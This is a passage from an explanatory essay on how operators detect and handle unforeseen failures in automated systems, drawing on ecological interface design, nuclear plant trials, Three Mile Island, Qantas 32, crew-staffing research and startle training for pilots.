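Now the tank starts to leak at 2 litres per second. Both flow meters still read 10, which is normal. The level falls by 1 millimetre per second, so a low-level alarm set half a metre below normal will not sound for more than eight minutes. An ecological display might draw the two flows as bars, one above the other, and join their ends with a line. The line is vertical when the flows are equal and slopes when the level should be rising or falling. After one minute the line is still vertical but the level has dropped 6 centimetres, so the operator can see that water is leaving by a route the meters do not measure.

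The balance reveals the leak even if nobody foresaw it. A cracked wall or a drain valve left open would break the balance in the same way. A similar check works for energy in a cooling loop. The heat the coolant carries away should equal its flow rate times its heat capacity times its rise in temperature. If that differs from the heat supplied, heat is going elsewhere or a reading is wrong.

However, a broken balance does not identify the fault. If the tank were sound but its level gauge drifted down by 1 millimetre per second, the display would look the same. The operator would need a second gauge to tell the two cases apart.

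Ecological design also requires laws that the designer can write down, such as conservation of mass. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) proposes this method for generative AI, but a paragraph or a program has no mass balance to check.

### Trials with licensed nuclear operators

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes the most relevant test, which took place at the OECD Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The researchers recruited six crews licensed to run a boiling water reactor identical to the simulated one and compared three sets of displays for the turbine side of the plant. The traditional set reproduced the plant's wall panels on computer screens, the advanced set added some graphics and small trend charts, and the third set was ecological. The alarm displays were the same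 in all three sets.

Each crew used each set in two scenarios, one with a fault that plant procedures covered and one with a fault they did not. The researchers divided each scenario into a detection phase, before the first alarm, and a mitigation phase, which lasted about 30 to 40 minutes after it. An expert scored the turbine operators against solutions that specialists had written in advance, and the researchers adjusted for workload in their analysis.

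Scores were markedly better with the ecological displays in the detection phase of the unanticipated scenarios, and the differences elsewhere were negligible. The interaction between display, scenario and phase accounted for 12% of the variance in scores (p = 0.02), but the type of display made no significant difference on average.

The theory had predicted this advantage for unanticipated faults. It had also predicted that ecological displays would help operators resolve those faults, but the displays did not. One possible reason is that an alarm draws everyone's attention to the problem, whatever display they have. Another is that the crews had years of experience with conventional displays but only about seven hours of training for the trial. Six crews are too few to settle this. Still, noticing an unanticipated fault before any alarm sounds could give operators several extra minutes,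 which is valuable in a process that develops slowly.

Results on situation awareness from the same research project are mixed. One analysis found that ecological displays helped in scenarios where operators could not rely on procedures, but not in scenarios that the procedures covered. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, reported that operators had comparable awareness with ecological and traditional displays, but expected the ecological displays to help after training and experience.

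*Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity* reported more favourable results from a separate trial with six licensed operators. With the ecological interface, operators responded and completed tasks faster in more than 80% of cases, and made about a quarter as many errors as with a conventional interface. The benefit again depended on the situation.

When Lau and colleagues wrote, more than 15 years after ecological design was introduced, the nuclear industry had not widely adopted it. They attributed this partly to a shortage of realistic trials. The effort required is probably another reason, because designers must analyse each plant system from its purpose down to its parts, and crews must learn unfamiliar displays.

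### Displays of the automation

In a highly automated system, the operator also needs to understand the machine that controls the process. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but still contributes to an accident. According to Mumaw, a flight crew should be able to tell:

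- what state the automation is in and what targets it is pursuing
- what limits its ability to reach those targets, and whether it is nearing an operational boundary
- whether its data are valid and its behaviour is reasonable in the circumstances
- how to intervene

Turkish Airlines 1951, whose throttle changed mode prematurely, illustrates this argument well. When a display shows only the mode, the crew must notice a small change and work out what it implies. A display built to Mumaw's list would also have clearly shown that the throttle was cutting power too early and that the aircraft was approaching its minimum speed.

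Crews also need to know what the automation will do next. MITRE, a US research organisation, quotes a pilot who missed an assigned altitude by 1,000 feet. The pilot complained that too many functions controlled speed and descent, and that any of them could affect how the aircraft levelled off. A display of the predicted flight path could have shown the error before it happened.

Mumaw's argument is strongest when the computers have the information the crew is missing. On Air France 447, they had rejected the airspeed data, but the fault screen did not show this. The argument is weaker for faults that designers did not foresee, because they cannot program a warning for a limit they don't know about. No cockpit display could have warned the crew of Aloha 243 about the cracks in the fuselage. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that classifying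 failures directly shows how to prevent them, but thinks it could help testers identify hazards. Testers could use Mumaw's list this way too, checking what the interface would show in each kind of failure.

Operators may also reject automation they do not understand. The review *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) reports that advanced process control can seem counterintuitive to operators used to controlling one variable at a time, and some disable it when they do not understand or trust its actions. Showing operators a model's predictions does not always solve this problem. In one battery study covered by the review, operators often saw that the predictions did not match the battery's actual condition, and trusted the model less. That loss of trust was appropriate if the model was wrong.

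An automated system that misperceives its surroundings may give no warning. Two recent driving studies simulate such silent failures in cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. One of them, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), examines how drivers intervene under different control modes when the automation steers towards a side collision with a motorcycle. The researchers warned participants that the system might misdetect objects and cause collisions, and a failure occurred in every automated drive. These drivers therefore had much more reason to stay alert than someone whose car has worked reliably for years.

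*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tests a head-up display that overlays cues on the driver's view of the road to help the driver anticipate events. Such a display can help with silent failures if it marks what the car has detected, because a driver who sees an unmarked motorcycle knows that the car has missed it. If the display shows only the car's conclusion that the road is clear, it repeats the car's error.

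### Feeling the machine's commands

A display can also use touch. Someone steering by hand knows which way they have just turned the wheel, but a supervisor usually sees only the vehicle's later response. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) tested whether supervisors do better if they can feel the automation's command. Unlike in shared control, the supervisor's hand does not influence the machine.

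In their experiment, an experimenter stood in for the automation and used a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets. The joystick set the cursor's speed, so a push on the stick came before most of the resulting movement. Ten participants watched the screen and pressed a key to show which target they thought the cursor was following. In one condition they rested a hand on a second joystick that moved with the first. In another they could see the second joystick move but did not touch it, and in a third it stayed still.

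Participants identified the right target 88.3% of the time by touch, 84.7% when they could only see the joystick move, and 86.6% when it stayed still and they had no extra display. Only the difference between touch and sight was statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that touch was better than no extra display. Participants took the least time on average to identify a new target by touch, at 0.49 seconds, compared with 0.61 seconds with no extra display. The experimenter tracked the targets less accurately in some conditions than in others, which affected how easy the task was. Some participants found the moving joystick distracting when they could only see it, which suggests that an extra visual display can make supervision worse. Touch is promising for continuous control such as steering, but it is hard to see how it could convey why a machine has changed its plan.

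### Why most alarms can be false

Alarms are meant to free operators from watching everything, but when faults are rare, even an accurate alarm will usually be false. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 hours. The alarm detects 99% of faults, and sounds falsely in only 0.1% of hours without a fault. Over a million hours there will be 100 hours with a fault, and the alarm will sound in 99 of them. It will also sound falsely in about 1,000 of the remaining 999,900 hours. The chance that any given alarm is true is therefore about 9%:

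99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

An operator who dismisses every alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven. This makes it easier to understand why crews in earlier incidents like Air France 447 considered their stall warnings irrelevant, although nobody has measured the rates for those warnings. Better detection would hardly help, since catching every fault would still leave only about 9% of alarms true. Cutting false alarms tenfold would help much more, since about half of all alarms would then be true.

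Making the system more reliable, by contrast, makes the alarm less believable. If the fault occurred in only 1 of 100,000 hours and the alarm stayed the same, about 1% of alarms would be true. A control room also has many alarms. With 100 of this kind, each sounding falsely about once in 1,000 hours, operators would hear a false alarm about every ten hours.

A 9% chance of a fault is still about 900 times the usual chance, so the operator should check. The display can make checking quick by putting the evidence beside the alarm, such as the broken mass balance in the tank. A designer can also require two detectors to agree. If each had the same error rates as the single detector and they failed independently, about 99% of joint alarms would be true, while the share of faults detected would fall only from 99% to 98%. The airspeed probes on Air France 447 did not fail independently.

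### When the display is wrong

*Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how one faulty sensor can spoil a display that combines many readings. In an experiment by Moray and colleagues, a graphic display combined readings from 35 sensors into a single curve, which generally helped people detect and diagnose faults. But when one sensor failed, the curve became so distorted that it was very hard to interpret, although the plant was normal. On ordinary gauges, the other 34 readings would have remained usable.

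A wrong display can also look normal. In the tank example, suppose the designer saves money by leaving out the inflow meter and calculating inflow from the outflow and the change in level. If the level gauge drifts up by 1 millimetre per second, the computer will calculate an inflow of 12 litres per second. The operator sees more water entering than leaving and a rising level, which is consistent but false. The display cannot show a mismatch between the flows and the level, because the computer calculates the inflow from the other two readings.

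Reising and Sanderson tested this problem with 44 students who controlled a simulated pasteurisation plant, according to the NRC review. Each student had either an ecological display or a conventional diagram, and either a full or minimal set of sensors. Students with the ecological display and full sensors diagnosed faults best, while those with the ecological display and minimal sensors did worst. In every group except the best, fewer than half of the diagnoses were correct. Installing ecological displays without adding sensors could therefore make diagnosis worse.

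The same risk applies to explanations. An explanation gives the operator a reason to accept an output, but if the machine derives both from the same faulty data, they will agree. In the tank example, the calculated inflow in effect explains the false rise in level. Without it, the operator might have wondered where the extra water was coming from. Showing how a machine reached its conclusion helps only if the operator can check some part of the reasoning against independent evidence.

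Noisy sensors cause related problems. In experiments by St-Cyr and Vicente, students controlled a simulated pair of reservoirs using either a plain physical diagram or one with added graphics showing how the system was functioning. When the researchers made selected sensors very noisy, performance fell only in the group with the added graphics, which had relied on shapes that the noise distorted. Most of this research used students and simple simulations, so experienced crews might cope better.

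Professional operators do not always catch bad readings either. In a study at Halden, two crews managed simulated accidents with missing or incorrect indications. They detected the bad readings in most scenarios, often by comparing them with other instruments or by opening a valve and checking whether the indication responded. When they missed one, they were busy with other aspects of the accident or absorbed in the details of a procedure.

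More information also takes time to use. In *Ecological Interface Design*, a master's thesis at Delft, Bijsterbosch (2015) had 16 people control simulated air traffic with the help of computer advice. The position data were sometimes faulty. Participants were better at detecting the sensor failures when the display showed the links between the physical data and the functions they supported, but they took longer to respond to the advice, apparently because they were checking it. That trade-off may be worthwhile in a power plant, but an air traffic controller may have only minutes or seconds to prevent a collision.

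Information overload can be worst at a handover. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) warns that when a remote operator takes control of an autonomous ship, sensor data may arrive faster than the operator can process it. One remedy is to show less at first. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, designers at Halden developed large screens that show a plant's overall state in a form operators can grasp quickly, and left the details to desktop displays.

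### Showing doubt

Some control engineers would let software detect bad sensors. Advocates of ecological design reply that such software compares readings with a model, which may be inadequate in a situation nobody anticipated. They want the operator to see the evidence and diagnose the problem. A system can combine the two approaches by having software check the readings it can and the display mark the rest as unverified.

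The NRC review recommends keeping graphical displays but making their weaknesses visible. Software can compare a reading with other sensors or a model's prediction, and the display can then mark it as valid, invalid or unknown. Designers can also distinguish measured values from calculated ones. In the tank example, that would warn the operator that the high inflow was only inferred from the level gauge. According to the review, separating the two gets harder as digital systems combine more data, since much of the safety-critical information on modern displays is calculated.

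Displays can also show how old their data is. A frozen reading looks the same as a steady one unless the operator can see when it last changed or arrived. The review suggests showing communication delays, especially when they are longer than usual.

Finally, a display can show that its sources disagree instead of choosing one or averaging them. In the 747 study by Casner and colleagues, most pilots followed the lagging altimeter when the system that announces instrument faults was off. This is evidence that pilots benefit from automatic comparison, but also that they may not cross-check the instruments when it fails. Even with a clear message that two altimeters disagree, the crew has to decide which one to believe while still flying safely.

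## Stabilising the system before finding the fault

A crew whose altimeters disagree has to keep the aircraft safe and find out which instrument is wrong. The same people usually do both jobs, which compete for their attention. Finding a fault can take a long time, and an aircraft or a reactor may be damaged before anyone succeeds. Some engineers therefore propose that operators first take actions that keep the system safe under almost any fault, then look for the cause or leave that to a colleague.

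In the 747 study by Casner and colleagues, most pilots slowed towards a stall despite diagnosing the problem correctly. The nuclear industry began to separate stabilising the system from diagnosing the fault after an accident in which operators did harm by acting on a wrong diagnosis.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the turbine of the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped, probably because of trouble in the equipment that purifies the plant's water. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck and stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of what the reactor's cooling system could hold.

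A light on the control panel went out when the power that opened the valve went off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The plant had installed this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but the President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only the command to the valve, not its position. A temperature gauge for the pipe downstream of the valve could have revealed the fault. According to Surfing Complexity's blog post *Your lying virtual eyes*, the gauge was behind a seven-foot panel, and nobody had trained the operators to use it.

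According to an American Institute of Physics (AIP) account of the first minutes, two closed valves were also keeping emergency water from the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Each valve had a warning light. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valves and open them.

Meanwhile, about two minutes after the turbine stopped, pumps had automatically begun to inject water into the reactor. The operators cut this flow back because the water level was high in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. Their training had conditioned them to keep that level within limits, and they took the high level to mean that the system had too much water. In fact, the falling pressure had allowed the coolant to boil, and steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer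 while the core was losing water.

The operators could have prevented the meltdown without finding the stuck valve. If they had left the injection pumps running, the accident would have been minor.

The plant had an emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve, but according to the President's Commission, it did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve, the block valve. The NRC, which licensed the plant, had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size.

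### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before the accident, emergency procedures were event-based. Each one covered a particular event, such as a broken steam pipe, so operators had to identify the event before they knew what to do. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, points out that even operators who had found the right procedure got little help from it if the equipment it relied on was out of order.

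The NRC's plan of action after the accident called for new procedures, and *Guidelines for Preparing Emergency Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (Morgenstern, Clausen and colleagues, 1981) advised plants on how to write them. The new procedures are symptom-based, so operators respond to the plant's readings without needing to know which event caused them. Operators also monitor a short list of critical safety functions, which protect the core and contain its radioactive material after any event. These include stopping the nuclear reaction, keeping the core covered with water, removing its heat, and keeping the reactor vessel and the containment building intact.

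In a simplified version of the Three Mile Island accident, a crew using event-based procedures first confirms that the reactor has shut down. They then compare the alarms with a list of events and pick the closest match. The relief valve's light is out and the pressurizer is nearly full, so a leak looks unlikely and the crew doesn't use the leak procedure. They may carry out every step of another procedure correctly and still uncover the core.

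Under symptom-based procedures, the crew also starts by confirming the shutdown, then checks whether the coolant is safely below its boiling point, which depends on the pressure. At 155 bar, a typical pressure for this type of reactor, water boils at about 345°C, so coolant at 300°C has a margin of 45 degrees. If the pressure falls to 80 bar, the boiling point falls to about 295°C and the same coolant boils. The crew needs only a pressure, a temperature and a table to see this. They keep the injection pumps running until the margin returns, even if the pressurizer level is high. They then check that the steam generators are receiving water, which would reveal the closed valves, and look for the leak only after that.

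Acting on a symptom can be unsafe. The operators at Three Mile Island were acting on one when they cut the injection, but the symptom they had learned to control was a poor guide to how much water covered the core. The new procedures are better because engineers chose better symptoms, based on their beliefs about how the plant behaves. If one of those beliefs is false, every crew that follows the procedure will make the same mistake. Downer's argument about epistemic accidents therefore applies to the list of safety functions as well as to the hardware.

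Generic actions can also strain equipment and lose money unnecessarily. Injecting cold water into a hot reactor strains the metal, and the crew may later find that the problem was a bad gauge. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that shuts down for a day forgoes 24,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, worth $1.2 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. That loss is small compared with a meltdown, but if it happened every week, managers would soon press operators to diagnose first. Designers can reduce both the strain and the lost revenue by putting quick, reversible actions at the start of a procedure.

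The new procedures also took years to introduce. In December 1982 the NRC told every plant to submit a plan for upgrading its procedures. NRC's *Inspection Procedure for Upgraded Emergency Operating Procedures* records that the agency began auditing the results in 1984. After several audits it issued an information notice, which it uses to alert plants to possible problems. Such audits can show whether a plant has written its procedures properly, but not how many accidents the procedures prevent.

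### The shift technical advisor

The NRC also required plants to add a shift technical advisor. *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021), a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations, gives the history. Every US nuclear plant had to have an advisor on duty by 1 January 1980. The advisor needed a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The original guidance gave the advisor no duties at the controls and no command over the crew. In an emergency, the advisor typically combines readings from several instruments to check each critical safety function, and advises the supervisor on what to do.

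This arrangement separates the two jobs more completely than a procedure can. An adviser who has not been working the controls has no earlier decisions to defend and can look at the whole plant. At Three Mile Island, someone with this training who was watching pressure and temperature might have realised that the coolant was boiling.

The NRC meant the adviser's post to be temporary, until plants had better-qualified operators and better control rooms. In 1985 it decided that a senior operator could also serve as the adviser, and said it preferred this arrangement, ideally with the shift manager in both roles. Combining the posts is cheaper and ensures that the adviser knows the plant. But the person in command then also has to step back and provide the second opinion, and will be busiest when the crew most needs it.

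The NRC's reviews of the post were favourable. In 1985 it found that shift crews had become better at diagnosing and responding to accidents, although operator training and control rooms had also improved. In 1989 it called the adviser "a worthwhile addition to the operating staff", and in 1993 its staff concluded that plants still needed one. These are a regulator's judgements rather than comparisons of accidents with and without an adviser, which would be hard to make in the United States because every operating power reactor has an adviser and serious accidents are very rare. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing* describes occasional events that raised doubts about whether a shift had enough people, but NRC staff decided that these did not justify a new general requirement.

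An adviser is expensive because staffing the post day and night takes about five full-time employees, each working about 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours. NuScale, which designs small reactors, proposed to do without the adviser and run up to 12 reactors with as few as three licensed operators. In its control room, software continuously monitors the critical safety functions, alerts the operators to changes and directs them to the relevant procedure steps.

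The NRC staff agreed that a NuScale plant does not need an adviser. In validation tests, crews assessed the safety functions well within the time allowed. The design also requires no operator action in any of the accidents it has to withstand, and each reactor should stay safe for at least 72 hours without help. This long period is a strong argument because it leaves time to bring in outside experts. The software is a less complete replacement for the adviser because it only checks the functions on the designers' list using the plant's own sensors, whereas an engineer can also question the list and the sensors. Later NRC guidance for new types of reactor lets companies propose their own staffing, but they must still explain how operators will get engineering help in all plant conditions.

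### Flying without a reliable airspeed

Pilots use a similar routine when they can't trust their airspeed readings. In steady flight, an aircraft's speed depends mainly on its weight, nose angle (pitch), thrust, and the position of its flaps and landing gear. Manufacturers can therefore work out in advance which combinations of pitch and thrust give a safe speed. The pilot sets one of these combinations before comparing the airspeed instruments to find out whether any of them is right.

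The routine works because the instruments that show nose angle and engine power do not rely on the airspeed probes. Operators in other fields could use the same idea, as long as the safe action depends on information the fault has not affected.

Pilots still need to do a little diagnosis, because they have to recognise that the airspeed is unreliable before they can choose this routine. The crew of Air France 447 recognised this but never set the pitch and thrust. The routine is meant to protect confused pilots, so it has to be easy to remember in that state, and pilots need to practise it among distracting alarms.

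A standard action can be dangerous in a situation it wasn't designed for. Surfing Complexity gives the example of a Learjet 60 that overran a runway in South Carolina in 2008, killing four people. Its tyres burst and damaged sensors in the wheel well while the pilots were using reverse thrust to stop. The engineers had designed the system to cancel reverse thrust after a malfunction, because reverse thrust in flight could make the aircraft hard to control. On the runway, the engines therefore pushed the aircraft forwards while the pilots were trying to slow it down.

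### Qantas 32

Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard, left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010. About four minutes after take-off, at 7,000 feet, the crew heard two bangs. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, found that an oil fire had caused a turbine disc in one of the left engines to break loose, spin too fast and burst. The engine did not behave as its manufacturer had expected from design and testing, and the damage was worse than the model in the regulators' guidance predicted. One fragment cut wiring in the wing, and another cut wires under the fuselage that backed up some of the same systems.

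The captain, Richard de Crespigny, immediately used the autopilot to hold altitude and heading. He expected the automatic throttle to reduce power as the aircraft levelled off, but noticed that it had stopped working and pulled the levers back himself. At this point the crew had little idea what had happened. The aircraft's central monitoring display showed a flood of messages, many with a procedure to complete. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's “professional” response* lists failures in the electrical system, the brakes, the fuel system and the flight controls, among others. The crew considered returning at once or climbing, but decided to hold at their present altitude while they worked through the messages.

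Five pilots were on the flight deck instead of the flight's usual three, because one check captain was assessing de Crespigny and another was supervising the assessor. Both check captains had more than 17,000 flying hours, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. NYCAviation reports that the captain flew with the autopilot while the crew managed the procedures. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing, and the Flight Safety Foundation says passengers pointed out damage to him. He saw a trail of fuel about half a metre wide. One check captain spoke to the passengers over the public address system.

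De Crespigny later said he coped with the messages by no longer trying to keep track of everything that had failed, and asking instead which systems still worked and whether they were enough to fly and land. The crew's actions fit that account. They tested how the damaged aircraft responded to its controls before they tried to land. They also had to work out how much runway they needed, which was difficult with so many faults to enter into the calculation. They did not need to understand the burst disc to land the aircraft, which stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

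Asking what still works turns a long, unfamiliar list of faults into a short list of needs that pilots already know, such as lift, thrust, control and brakes, much like a list of critical safety functions. However, the ATSB credited the crew with working as a competent team in accordance with standard procedures, so they did not simply replace those procedures with improvisation.

It is also a single case with favourable conditions. The weather was clear, the autopilot kept working and the crew had time. There were five pilots, so the captain could concentrate on flying while others dealt with the messages, looked at the wing and talked to the passengers, and nobody can say how two pilots would have managed.

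### What a second person contributes

Aircraft manufacturers, however, have proposed having fewer pilots at the controls. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. "Single-pilot operations" would remove the second pilot entirely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to assess both ideas. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations are as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

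This is largely because pilots check each other's work. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone made an error in choosing a diversion airport while handling a medical emergency in the cabin. The error went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision. Aircraft systems might be able to check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that replaces cross-checking in general.

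A second pilot also notices when the first is unwell. In an older simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect that the other pilot had become subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. In their own simulator study, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

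A colleague asleep nearby is a poor substitute for one in the next seat. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and the returning pilot also has to learn what has happened. Some crews said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. The captain of Air France 447 had the same difficulty when he returned to a cockpit already in crisis. Pilots thought it unrealistic to make a colleague, especially a captain, wait out a fixed recovery period during an emergency. Pilots who expected their workload to rise and called for help early had an easier time than those who waited. This suggests operators should call an adviser before they are sure they need one.

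Although other results favoured two pilots, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as in normal operations. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and the experiment had few participants. The manufacturers also had not given the researchers details of the systems that would support a lone pilot, so better cockpits could change the conclusion. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends single-pilot operations on large airliners. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit from the sleeping-pilot arrangement unless regulators also relaxed the limits on flying hours.

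How much a second person helps depends on whether the two can be wrong for different reasons. As an illustration with invented numbers, take an operator and an adviser who each misread 10 emergencies in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 emergency in 100. Now let half of each person's errors come from misleading instruments that fool them both. They will then both be wrong in about 5 emergencies in 100:

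0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

Even if the crew always follows whichever of them is right, the adviser now roughly halves the errors instead of cutting them to a tenth. A second adviser looking at the same screens would add almost nothing, but someone with different information, like the second officer who went to look at the wing, adds much more.

### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations try to build these checks into everyday work. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws on research into high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids, that run dangerous technology with few accidents. This research was partly a reaction to Perrow, who argued after Three Mile Island that catastrophic accidents are inevitable in sufficiently complex systems.

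According to this research, staff in such organisations assume that the system can fail in ways they have not yet seen. They study near misses and treat a long quiet period as a reason to look harder. They bring in people with different training so that someone will question the first explanation of an event. A small group always keeps a detailed picture of what the system is doing and considers whether anything besides the known inputs could be causing its behaviour. Anyone may halt operations, and people with the relevant expertise can make decisions whatever their rank. Teams also practise combining familiar actions in new ways.

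These habits make it easier to stabilise first, because a junior operator who can stop the system does not have to convince others of the cause before acting. The evidence for them is weaker than the descriptions suggest, because researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Without a comparison with similar organisations that had accidents, it is hard to tell which habits matter. The habits also cost money, since they require extra staff and time for practice.

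Dietterich argues that a person and an AI system used together in high-risk work should meet the same standard. He suggests building AI systems from several different models, so that an error in one is less likely to decide the outcome. As with human advisers, this helps less if the models make the same errors. He also wants AI systems to work out new plans with people and pass problems to whoever has the right expertise.

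He would not allow AI in settings where the surrounding organisation cannot be reliable. His example is police face recognition in South Wales. Over 15 deployments at public events, the system led officers to 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were false. A team with time to check every alarm might manage this safely, but an officer with a body camera could not do so while confronting someone believed to be armed.

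Dietterich's most ambitious suggestion is that AI should also monitor the people for signs such as overconfidence or falling attention, and have the power to halt operations when it finds them. His paper, a short note, reports no test of the idea. Halting could work for a reactor, but an airliner cannot halt in flight.

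## Training operators for failures nobody has listed

To stabilise an aircraft before finding the fault, a crew must recognise that something is wrong and recall the routine while alarms are sounding. The pilots of Air France 447 had practised losing their airspeed readings in a simulator, but it did not help them. Some researchers blame training in which crews rehearse a fixed list of failures, each in its usual form. Such a list leaves out failures that nobody foresaw, and pilots may learn to handle the rehearsed version of a failure but not the real one.

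### Why rehearsed emergencies go well

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a simulator, in the form the pilots knew from training. All 18 responded correctly to each one, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met in training, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

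The pilots responded correctly in the familiar version, so they knew what to do. They seem to have lacked practice at recognising an emergency. In flight, a pilot has to notice a change, work out which emergency it is, remember the response and carry it out. In a scheduled drill, the pilot already knows that an engine will fail just after take-off, so there is nothing to work out. Such a test measures only recall and execution, and a pilot with a perfect score may still not know what to do when the same failure happens without warning.

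Instructors can easily fix part of this problem by keeping the same emergencies and changing when and how they appear. But all the emergencies in this experiment came from the standard training list. The experiment is evidence that known faults are harder to handle in an unfamiliar form, but we can infer little from it about how pilots cope with a fault they have never heard of.

### Startle and surprise

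Startle and surprise have different causes and need different training, although pilots often use the words interchangeably. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, describe startle as a response to something sudden and intense that might be a threat. Within about a tenth of a second, the eyes blink and the shoulders rise by reflex. If the threat continues, the heart speeds up and the body releases stress hormones. Thunder can startle a pilot even when a storm was forecast and the thunder is not much of a surprise. Surprise is a response to an event that does not match what the person expected and that they cannot immediately explain. A display that quietly goes dark can cause surprise without startle.

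A surprised operator has to revise their picture of the situation, which psychologists call a frame. Suppose the airspeed reading starts falling by one knot per second just after take-off. The pilot's first frame is probably that the aircraft is losing speed, which calls for lowering the nose. If the aircraft were slowing, the climb would weaken and the controls would feel less responsive. The pilot checks and finds that the climb, the controls and the speed over the ground are all normal. These observations fit a different frame, in which the aircraft is flying normally and the airspeed indicator is wrong.

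This process can fail because a frame directs attention towards whatever fits it, so the pilot may never look at the ground speed. The pilot may also replace one wrong frame with another, or find no frame that fits and become confused. Revising a frame requires knowledge-based reasoning, which takes effort and gets worse under stress. An event that both startles and surprises the operator is therefore especially dangerous, because the operator needs to reason when it is hardest to do so.

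Chen and colleagues measured how startle and surprise affected the spare attention of 26 professional pilots, who each flew eight scenarios in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Slower clicks indicated less spare attention. Each extra point on a five-point startle scale slowed them by 49 milliseconds, so the most startled pilots would be about a fifth of a second slower than the calmest. Surprise had no significant effect of its own.

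Handling the aircraft mattered more than startle or surprise. With both taken into account, pilots were still 257 milliseconds slower after an engine failure than during a normal take-off. The effects of a lightning strike or a blank display, which needed no correction at the controls, soon passed. Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less. All the pilots knew they were safe in a simulator, so a real emergency would probably startle them more. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* calls for research into how intense or threatening an event must be to startle a pilot.

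In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) had 27 trainee pilots fly a simulated single-engine aircraft. The trainees deviated about 14% more from their assigned heading, altitude and speed during an unexpected stall, the urgent event, than during an instrument failure. Urgency had a much larger effect on 25 trainees in a less familiar twin-engine aircraft. Peng and colleagues take this as a reason to train people on several aircraft types, but the urgent event in the twin was an engine failure instead of a stall, which may explain some of the difference.

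Some courses teach pilots to manage the startle reaction itself. *Startle Effect Management*, by Field, Boland and colleagues, reports a test of one such technique for the European regulator. The researchers found that it improved how pilots gathered information after an unexpected event, and that trainers could teach it in limited time. The Flight Safety Foundation describes another course, a briefing and an hour in the simulator, that taught crews to stabilise the aircraft first, using a fixed series of callouts that a shaken pilot might remember. Crews put the nose on the horizon, set power to 80% and levelled the wings, and only then analysed the problem.

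There is less evidence on whether such courses help in real flights. APS, a company that sells this kind of training, cites a 2025 survey of 239 airline pilots who had learned a method for managing startle and surprise. Of those who had since been startled or surprised in flight, 89% credited the training with at least some benefit. The survey relied on pilots' own impressions and had no untrained pilots for comparison. Startle training gives operators a better chance of thinking clearly, but they still need knowledge that helps them work out what has gone wrong.

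### Unpredictable and varied practice

Varied practice is one way to build that understanding. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested this in 2018 with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft that most of them did not know well. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, lasting about half an hour in total, and each run included either an engine failure or a rudder failure.

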